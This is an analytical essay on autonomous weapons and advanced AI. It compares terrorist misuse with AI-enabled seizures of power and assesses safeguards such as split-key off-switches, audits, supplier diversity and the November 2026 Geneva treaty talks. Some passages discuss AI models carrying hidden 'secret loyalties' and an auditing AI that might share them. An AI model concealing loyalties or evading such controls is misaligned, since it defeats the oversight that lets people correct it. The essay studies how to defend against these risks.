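Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked the two dangers unusually clearly in a January 2026 essay on AI risk. He wrote that the misuse of AI to seize power deserves worry "likely substantially more so" than its misuse for destruction by small actors. The essay imagines that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, made up of 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and much faster than a person. Amodei argued that a national security adviser should worry, among other things, that terrorists or other rogue actors could use some of these systems to do far more damage than they could alone, and that a dictator or a rogue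 company could use them to dominate everyone else.

He bases this partly on the argument about refusal. He also thinks that millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home. He put the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits, but he also included democracies and AI companies, even though he heads an AI company himself.

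Amodei's case about small actors is mainly about biology, not a militia with ten thousand drones. He concentrated on biological weapons because they could kill so many people and are so hard to defend against. The people with the skill to make a plague usually have careers and no wish to kill strangers, but AI could give that skill to people who want to kill strangers and usually lack it.

His ranking doesn't establish whether he considers an automated army more dangerous than militias' drones. He ranks biology as the worst thing small actors could do with AI, and seizing power as worse still, so he may well place a militia's drones below both. But his category of seizing power includes mass surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice from AI, as well as weapons. Someone could believe that all of these together are worse than a plague and still believe that an automated army alone is a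 smaller danger than drone swarms in the hands of many militias.

The ranking also assumes that extremely capable AI arrives soon. If it takes decades, armed groups will have a long time to use simpler weapons before any ruler can do without soldiers. Amodei was describing what deserves worry, and he cautioned that he did not mean to claim that any of the risks in his essay were certain, or even likely.

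### Warnings about armed groups

On the other side, Stuart Russell's 2022 article is one of the more detailed warnings about non-state use. Russell thought the arms race between major powers was getting plenty of attention and home-made autonomous weapons much less. He thought they could become small enough for a million to fit in a standard shipping container. He called large swarms "the real threat", but only in contrast to small numbers of home-made weapons. Coups and repression don't come up in the article, but he had warned about both dangers six years earlier, so it would be a mistake to cite him as ranking armed groups higher.

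Russell's casualty estimates do affect the ranking, though. In the worked example near the start, armed groups kill 100 people in an attack every two years, an average of 50 deaths a year. Suppose that one attack in a hundred instead uses a swarm that kills 50,000 people. That would happen only once every 200 years, but it would raise the average to about 300 deaths a year. To be the larger danger, a seizure of power would then have to do as much harm as about 10,000 deaths, up from about 1,700. Anyone who accepts Russell's upper range, in which swarms eventually kill millions, would put that threshold much higher. Paul Scharre, who doubted that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks, would presumably keep it near 1,700.

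In 2018, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) also warned about armed groups, arguing that advanced weapons greatly increase the force available to groups with little money or power and give them a status that only a handful of countries have had. This is true of their relative power, but the absolute gain can still be small. If a group that could kill 10 people can now kill 100, its power has grown tenfold, but the potential toll has risen by only 90. The toll rises by 1,000 if an army that could kill 10,000 people becomes just a tenth more powerful.

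Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports a legal argument that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made on 13 November 2026, three days before the weapons conference opened in Geneva. He said states must reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons "for unauthorized use" to protect their people's right to life, and he thought the most effective way to do so would be to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people. His office's warning about armed groups and criminal organisations fits this argument, because a government that lets such weapons reach a cartel has failed to protect the cartel's victims.

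Türk was worried about governments as well. News' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026) reports that he opposed autonomous weapons in policing, including less-lethal ones, because a machine can't assess whether force is necessary. In June he had told the UN Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons "cannot become a license for atrocity crimes", according to TAG24's *UN rights head warns against use of robot weapons*. His objection to police use is about a machine's poor judgement, which is not quite the same as the fear that it will obey a ruler whom officers would have refused. He named both state and non-state users but didn't rank the dangers they pose.

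The Red Cross is more definite about proliferation than Türk's office is. ICRC (2026) states that autonomous weapons "will proliferate" and that their unlawful users will include armed groups and criminal organisations. It does not estimate how many people these groups would kill, or how that number would compare with deaths from unlawful use by armies.

Speaking about AI more broadly, UNIDIR director Robin Geiss warned reporters on 20 October 2026 that armed groups already use it for operational planning, execution and logistics, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports that he expects these groups to manage more sophisticated operations as the tools become easier to use. If he is right, poor organisation will hold them back less than it does now. But a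 group that uses AI to plan its supply routes is still a long way from having autonomous weapons.

Geiss spoke mostly about national armies, where he sees human judgement being crowded out. UA.News' *UNIDIR director warns machine warfare is approaching* also reports his remark that a small number of states and companies are shaping security in ways that traditional arms control was not designed for. That remark is about concentrated influence, though not specifically about coups. UNIDIR's new forum on military AI works on responsible conduct by industry, shared definitions, and misuse by non-state armed groups. None of these areas is devoted to governments that use the technology against their own citizens. All five major nuclear powers fund the centre that runs the forum, and they would probably agree more readily to research on militias than to research on how they police their own populations.

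The Geneva Academy, which researches the law of war and human rights, found a similar emphasis among diplomats, who discussed the proliferation of autonomous weapons almost exclusively in terms of terrorist groups. This doesn't show that they had compared the two dangers and found terrorism worse, because diplomats represent governments and are unlikely to name their own leaders as a threat. Their emphasis also leaves out proliferation to other governments. For example, a president whose country has no arms industry could buy an automated force abroad.

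### Who would become harder to overthrow?

An online debate among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, compared authoritarian abuse and terrorism more directly. It began around 2020, when one of them reviewed the arguments about autonomous weapons and concluded that the weapons would probably do more good than harm. But the reviewer wanted critics to worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, which seemed more important and more neglected.

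One commenter agreed about the power struggle but thought the reviewer had underestimated how much damage authoritarians and terrorists would do with the weapons. Much of the disagreement was about stability. Automated forces should make governments harder to overthrow, which is good only if the government is decent. The commenter argued that tyrannies would get most of the benefit, because decent but weak governments couldn't afford enough machines and people rebel against decent governments much less often.

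Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten decent governments each face a 1% chance of violent overthrow in a given year, and ten tyrannies each face a 4% chance. If automated forces halve the risk for all of them, they prevent the overthrow of one decent government every 20 years and one tyranny every five, on average. If only half of the decent governments can afford automated forces, they prevent the overthrow of one decent government every 40 years.

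The reviewer replied that flawed democracies, including India, Nigeria, the Philippines and Ukraine, also face plenty of unrest, and that weak tyrannies would struggle to pay for the machines. Both points are fair, and they would bring the numbers for the two groups closer together. But the reviewer conceded that bad regimes would probably still gain more stability, because liberal governments would be more reluctant, for political reasons, to use such weapons against their own citizens. This reasoning holds even if people rebel against both kinds of government equally often.

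Another commenter was more worried about terrorism. They thought autonomous weapons might help small hostile groups more than anyone else, and that this could plausibly outweigh the benefits described in the review. The commenter said they did not know how large the effect was or how competent terrorists are, and nobody in the exchange offered an estimate.

These commenters were amateurs with little data, and their opinions shouldn't count for much as expert judgement. Their argument is useful because it identifies facts that would change the ranking. The first commenter's case is weaker if decent governments face as many rebellions as tyrannies do, and the second's is weaker if few terrorist groups could organise a large attack even with the weapons in hand. Official warnings about armed groups are rarely this specific. The debate also raises the possibility that a tyranny survives a rebellion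 it would otherwise have lost, a harm that a count of coups would miss because no one has seized power.

### What surveys of researchers measure

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how much concern various scenarios deserve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that about 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. About 73% also thought this of AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

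The scenarios do not quite match the two dangers, although the result looks like a tie. The example of engineered viruses points respondents towards biology, as in Amodei's essay. Rulers can control a population with cameras and censorship, so a respondent could be extremely concerned about the scenario about rulers without thinking of armed robots. That scenario also describes only rulers who already hold power, which leaves out a colonel or company head who wants to take it.

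A concern rating reflects severity as well as likelihood, and perhaps also reversibility and how soon the event could happen, so it can't be read as a probability. A researcher might be extremely concerned about an event with a 2% chance because it would be catastrophic, and only a little concerned about a nuisance that is almost certain. Each respondent decides how much weight to give each factor, so two people who both answer "extreme" may disagree a hundredfold about how likely the event is.

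The headline percentages also combine "substantial" and "extreme" answers. If 73 of 100 researchers chose "substantial" for one scenario and 73 chose "extreme" for another, the figure would be 73% for both, although the group would clearly be more worried about the second. Respondents don't have to make trade-offs either, since they can choose "extreme" for every scenario. Asking them to divide $100 million between preventing the two dangers would reveal more about their ranking, though some would then consider which problem is cheaper to fix.

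AI Impacts did ask for probabilities about another outcome. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Unlike "substantial concern", a 10% chance means the same thing to every respondent. But the 13-percentage-point difference between wordings suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

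AI researchers may not be the right people to rank the two dangers, either. They know a lot about how AI systems work, and perhaps something about how fast those systems will improve. But the ranking depends at least as much on whether soldiers obey unlawful orders and whether a militia can keep a large operation secret, and AI researchers have no particular expertise in those questions.

Forecasting surveys come closer to what the comparison needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which the institute asked forecasters for the chance of top-ten economies backsliding into authoritarianism. For many questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress. If they gave an event a 12% chance under rapid progress and a 9% chance under slow progress (invented figures), the three-point difference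 would be an estimate of the risk added by faster progress. The institute says that this identifies the added risk only partially. Forecasters may imagine that a world with rapid AI progress also differs in other ways, such as worse relations between the United States and China.

A forecast of backsliding would still include many cases that involve no automated force, such as a president filling the courts with loyalists and closing newspapers. To compare the two dangers directly, forecasters would need to estimate the chance, by the same date, of two narrower events, and how bad each would be: a seizure of power in which machines did most of the work of soldiers, and an attack by a non-state group in which autonomous weapons killed more than, say, 1,000 people. People who study coups and terrorism would be at least as useful on such a panel as people who build AI.

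## Rules that reduce one danger and raise the other

Several of the obvious ways to keep autonomous weapons from armed groups also make it easier for a government to abuse its power, and some of the obvious checks on rulers increase the danger from armed groups. For example, a government that watched every workshop, parts dealer and software download in the country could make it very hard for a militia to assemble ten thousand drones, but it could also use the same system to find anyone organising against it.

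### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every small group from doing something highly illegal, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

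Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government ban on the research would fail because the secret would leak or somebody would rediscover it, and there is too much glass to confiscate. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter people who don't care what happens to them. If one person in a million were like that, there would be about 8,000 worldwide, and each could destroy a city. The government would have to catch all of them while they were still preparing.

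He says this might require everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software to interpret the recordings, and officers who can send police or a drone when they see something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world economic output.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't judge whether such surveillance would be good on balance. He accepts that it could protect despotic regimes from rebellion. Even a system that a government built for emergencies and left mostly unused would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. But he points out that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a black ball might come with only days of warning. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a panic. This argument is weaker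 than it looks, because the careful people who build the system may not be the ones running it when the panic comes.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

Drones in the hands of armed groups would probably not be a "black ball" as Bostrom defines it. His threshold is the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. At Turchin's price of $30 per drone, one drone for each victim would cost about $37 billion, even if none failed. Bostrom does mention "vast swarms of killer drones", but as a weapon that might tempt states to strike first, and he thinks it is unclear how surveillance of citizens would help with that.

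The right amount of surveillance therefore depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. In the worked example near the start, attacks that each kill 100 people cause an average of 50 deaths a year. Surveillance that stops 90% of these attacks saves 45 lives a year. Suppose three states could suffer an automated seizure of power, and each seizure would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths (an invented figure). The surveillance is then worthwhile only if it raises each state's yearly chance of a seizure by less than 0.15 percentage points (45 / (3 × 10,000)).

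Stopping 99% of the attacks instead of 90% saves only another 4.5 lives a year, which would justify a further 0.015 points. In Bostrom's imaginary world, even those last few attacks are intolerable, so prevention has to be nearly perfect. Against drone attacks of this size, a government that insisted on near-perfect prevention would gain a lot of control over its citizens and save few extra lives.

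### Spreading the means more widely

The reverse policy is to let many people have the technology, so that no ruler can easily overpower the rest. In Myanmar, non-state groups armed themselves with commercial drones, which also helped them resist a junta. When China restricted the drone trade, the junta benefited.

Forethought deals with the conflict by treating each AI capability separately. It would share AI that is good at political strategy with the public wherever possible, because the main danger is that only one leader has it. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical systems. The public would not get AI that can design weapons, and several government bodies would oversee it.

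Some invented numbers show why a middle course may be attractive. Suppose that, over a decade, each holder of a dangerous system has a 10% chance of trying to seize power with it and a 5% chance of letting a copy escape to an armed group. Assume also that the holders act independently and that a plot to seize power can succeed only if more than half of them join.

| Holders | Chance that enough of them join a plot | Chance that at least one copy escapes |
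|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 23% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 99% |

Going from one holder to five removes most of the danger of a plot but adds 18 percentage points to the chance that a copy escapes. That is a bad trade-off if the escaped copy could kill millions, but a better one if a militia would struggle to use it. Going from five holders to a hundred reduces the danger of a plot by less than one further percentage point and makes an escape almost certain.

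### Eight measures compared

Not every rule involves a trade-off. The entries in this table are rough judgements about the likely direction of each effect.

| Measure | Danger from armed groups | Danger of a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Falls, though groups can still build some | Falls if the ban covers police and the ruler obeys it |
| Export controls | Falls for groups that need imported parts | Falls in countries without suppliers, may rise in those with them |
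| Limits on open AI models | Falls | Rises, because fewer outsiders can match the government |
| Keeping advanced systems in few hands | Falls, because there are fewer places to steal from | Rises sharply |
| Several-person authorisation | Falls slightly, because one stolen key is not enough | Falls if different bodies appoint the keyholders |
| Purchase from independent suppliers | May rise, because more firms hold the secrets | Falls for secret loyalties, little change for open orders |
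| Outside audit | Falls slightly if auditors find flaws that hijackers could use | Falls for secret loyalties, little change for open orders |
| Obedience to courts and legislatures | Little change | Falls while those bodies remain independent |

In theory, a ban on weapons that target people looks like the best rule, because if no government mass-produces them, there won't be thousands for a militia to steal or a president to send against a crowd. But drones built to hunt vehicles would remain legal, and new software could make some of them target people.

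Export controls are harder to assess because their effect depends on who controls the supply. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei proposes that democracies share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The others could threaten to cut off a member whose leader sent drones against parliament, but the threat would be weak against the country that made most of the chips. Amodei also wants every member to keep full authority over its own affairs, so it is unclear who would decide that a leader had broken the rule against repression.

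The same essay proposes a licensing system modelled on aviation safety. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. This could stop armed groups from getting dangerous help, but none of the tests checks whether a model would help the government's own leader seize power. A president could also use the licence to punish a company that refused to work with him. Amodei recognises this and asks for protections against political favouritism.

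Advanced AI would be easier to guard if it were all kept in one national project. Forethought accepts that this could also reduce the pressure to race, but warns that the project's own checks for secret loyalties would be unreliable, because the AI doing the checking might share them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest requiring armies to keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield and placing watchdogs in the centres that command autonomous weapons. Both measures keep people where they can refuse or report an order, and neither seems to help armed groups. But more soldiers die when armies keep people on the battlefield, and saving those lives is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

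### Testing the safeguards against a head of state

The last four measures in the table come from Forethought and Amodei. All four would hinder a coup by a colonel or a company head. They are harder to enforce against a head of state, because he appoints officials, signs contracts and can claim that national security requires an exception.

Forethought proposes two ways to require authorisation from several people. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so a general would have to go through them to move a large force. Alternatively, a large force could act as a single unit but need approval from several senior people, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

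When an attack needs the approval of several keyholders, who can dismiss them matters more than how many there are. Suppose an attack on parliament needs three keyholders, each of whom would approve it with probability 0.2. The chance that all three approve is 0.8%. But if the president can dismiss anyone who refuses, he will need an average of 12 replacements to find three willing people, which takes about three months at one a week. China's leaders did something similar in 1989 when they removed General Xu. If the courts and the legislature each appoint one of the keyholders, the president can replace only the third, and his chance of getting all three approvals stays at about 4%.

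**Independent suppliers.** If three companies build an army's machines, a secret loyalty in one company's machines affects only part of the force. Forethought adds that this protection fails if all three companies use the same AI to design their products. The measure does little against a head of state, who lawfully commands the machines whoever made them. A supplier could write limits into its contract, and Forethought argues that a government can't change such terms by itself, but the government can still switch suppliers, as the Pentagon tried to do when Anthropic refused its terms.

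**Outside audit.** Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and its training code, including the history of changes to that code. Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies in several places, so that anyone could detect later tampering. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when it was taken. An audit is also of limited use against a president who openly orders the developers to make the machines obey him. Legislators can learn from it what he has done, which helps if they still have time to act and he hasn't classified the findings.

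**Obedience to courts and legislatures.** Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. This could mean giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch", training the machines to recognise legitimate authority, or both. Of the four rules, only this one deals directly with an unlawful order from the lawful commander.

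Requiring military AI to obey the law gives a great deal of power to whoever interprets the law. Forethought warns that machines that deferred completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. Today, if a supreme court announced that it would also run the government, the army would presumably ignore it. One possible fix is to have the AI predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but that is hard to define and harder to test. A president could also gain control of machines that defer to a court by first filling the court with loyalists.

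Amodei and Forethought also consider a simpler rule, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Forethought would allow their use there only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, and leave any human insurrection to human soldiers. An engineer can check a rule about location more easily than a rule about legality. But the rule depends on the weapon detecting its location correctly, and a president could get around it by describing protesters as foreign invaders.

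None of these safeguards would reliably stop a popular president with several years, a loyal legislature and a compliant court. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but argues that some leaders will try to seize power only if they find an easy opportunity, and that removing a safeguard provokes the people who benefit from it. Leaders who don't know who will hold power next also have a reason to keep the protections. This seems right about opportunists, but the safeguards would mainly delay a determined leader. Delay helped in Seoul because parliament could still meet.

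### A switch that disables stolen weapons

Suppose a militia steals 200 drones from an army depot. The army can disable them remotely if each drone has a built-in receiver that shuts it down when it gets a secret code. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch, but to stop machines that attempt a coup. It wants the switch hard-coded, so that the switch doesn't depend on an AI model behaving as its makers intended.

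Whoever holds the code can disable any drone in the army. In the earlier twenty-unit model, a plotter needed 15 units. If all 20 are automated and he holds the code, he needs only a few. He could keep five running, for example, and shut down the other 15, leaving him with the only working force in the capital. The code also creates a weakness similar to that of central command, because an enemy who stole it could shut down the army's drones on the first day of a war.

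A remote off switch may not stop a careful thief, because he can remove the drone's antenna or block the signal. The army could instead design each drone to stop working unless it receives a new code every day, which the thief can't fake. But then an enemy who jams the army's radios for a day grounds the whole fleet, and a plotter who controls the codes can disable a rival's units by withholding them, which looks like a technical fault.

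Dividing the key helps prevent misuse. Cryptographers can split it among five people, for example, so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing about it. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse the switch and a 90% chance of being reachable in time when the army needs it.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that enough would misuse it | Chance that enough are reachable |
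|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 99% |
| All 5 | Almost zero | 59% |

A rule that requires three of five keyholders to agree is better than a single key on both counts, as long as the keyholders are independent, but they may not be. Bostrom notes that at one point during the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. Spreading the devices among several offices doesn't help if the people in those offices are plotting together.

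In battle, the keyholders can also all become unreachable at once. If there is a 20% chance that the enemy cuts off the headquarters where all five work, the chance of reaching at least three falls from 99% to about 79%. An officer travelling with the unit might still be reachable. The enemy could also try to kill three keyholders instead of destroying thousands of drones. Their deaths would ground the fleet if the drones need daily permission codes, but if the drones have only an off-switch, the army would just lose the ability to disable stolen weapons.

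Approval takes time as well. If three people must confirm an order one after another and each needs 40 seconds, the delay is two minutes, in which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 3.3 km. An army could tolerate that delay when deciding whether to disable stolen drones in a truck, but not before each shot at an incoming swarm.

The army can reduce these drawbacks by requiring more keys for larger decisions, an idea that Forethought mentions for changes in strategic objectives. One officer might be allowed to disable ten drones a day, while disabling more would require three of five keyholders. In an army with 1,000 drones, an officer who joined a plot could then disable only 1% of them in a day. A swarm could defend its assigned area without approval but need three keys to move to a new area, such as the capital. These rules would slow a coup while keeping the fighting fast. The hardest case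 is a software hijack of the whole force, when the army needs to disable hundreds of weapons at once and a two-minute delay could matter a great deal.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty might prevent some of these weapons from existing, so nobody would have to decide who controls them. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. This is an example of what Bostrom means by a limited capacity for global governance.

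Before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, most governments wanted to start negotiating. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for an instrument, according to Anews. Fifty states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, after which experts would present a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiating rules that would keep machines from killing without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

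Russia held up the opening day by disputing the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. It objected to the participation of the European Union and civil society groups, so the delegates had to talk informally, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes what happened to the text over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account of the wording is detailed.

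A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the United States and Russia had weakened the draft with alternatives such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". Later, "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" replaced the protocol. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates saw a version in which they would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

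Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with that law. It also suggested a much slower timetable, which RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* describes as five years to agree on a mandate and Head Topics describes as five years of negotiations. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Americans had looked for a compromise while the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks.

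Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules. At earlier meetings it had argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. That may be true of some weapons, but precision does not help when the danger comes from the person giving the orders. The humanitarian law that all three governments rely on regulates how armies fight, but it barely addresses who in a country should be able to command them.

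Other governments with arms industries had doubts too. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying the *Guardian*, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had reportedly joined the 50-state call a month earlier, so either they changed their minds or one of the reports simplifies their position. France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, which might explain the discrepancy.

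The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador, said the work should clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. It is, but the group must again agree by consensus, so the states that weakened the mandate can also weaken the instrument.

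RBC-Ukraine reports that two months earlier, in September, the American and Russian delegations removed from a draft UN text a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. This change may matter more for refusal than the argument over "negotiate", because the person checking targets is one of the few who could still refuse an order.

### What a treaty among states could reach

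Armed groups don't join treaties between states, but they get weapons from states. Since the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, governments have almost stopped selling such mines to one another, while armed groups still make their own. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise do little about a cell that adapts a few hobby drones, but keep factories from producing finished swarms that a militia could buy, steal or receive as a gift. The large swarms matter most if Russell's casualty estimates are right.

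Verification would be harder than for mines. An inspector can count drones but may not be able to tell whether their software lets them attack without approval, and the owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Limits on the number of armed drones would be easier to check, but armies that rely on remotely piloted ones would resist them.

A treaty under the CCW would do much less to prevent a seizure of power, because the convention applies to armed conflict. Its amended text expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, so a president who sent drones against demonstrators might not violate it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap, since it forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds.

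States could close this gap by banning production and possession, as the mine treaty does, because a ruler can't misuse machines his country never built. They could also prohibit police use, as Volker Türk has called for. Both rules go well beyond the November mandate and would limit governments' own power at home as well as their enemies' power abroad.

A determined ruler could also leave the treaty. The CCW allows a state to withdraw with a year's notice, and five European countries recently left the mine treaty because they feared Russia. The legislature and neighbouring states would at least be warned, and building a fleet from nothing would take longer than a year. If the ruler already has the fleet and only needs to change its software, the notice period gives them much less protection.

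Supporters of a treaty may now negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that governments can conclude a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would leave some of the most important makers of these weapons free to produce and supply them. It could still bind many of the countries that buy them, including some whose courts and legislatures would be least able to restrain an automated force.
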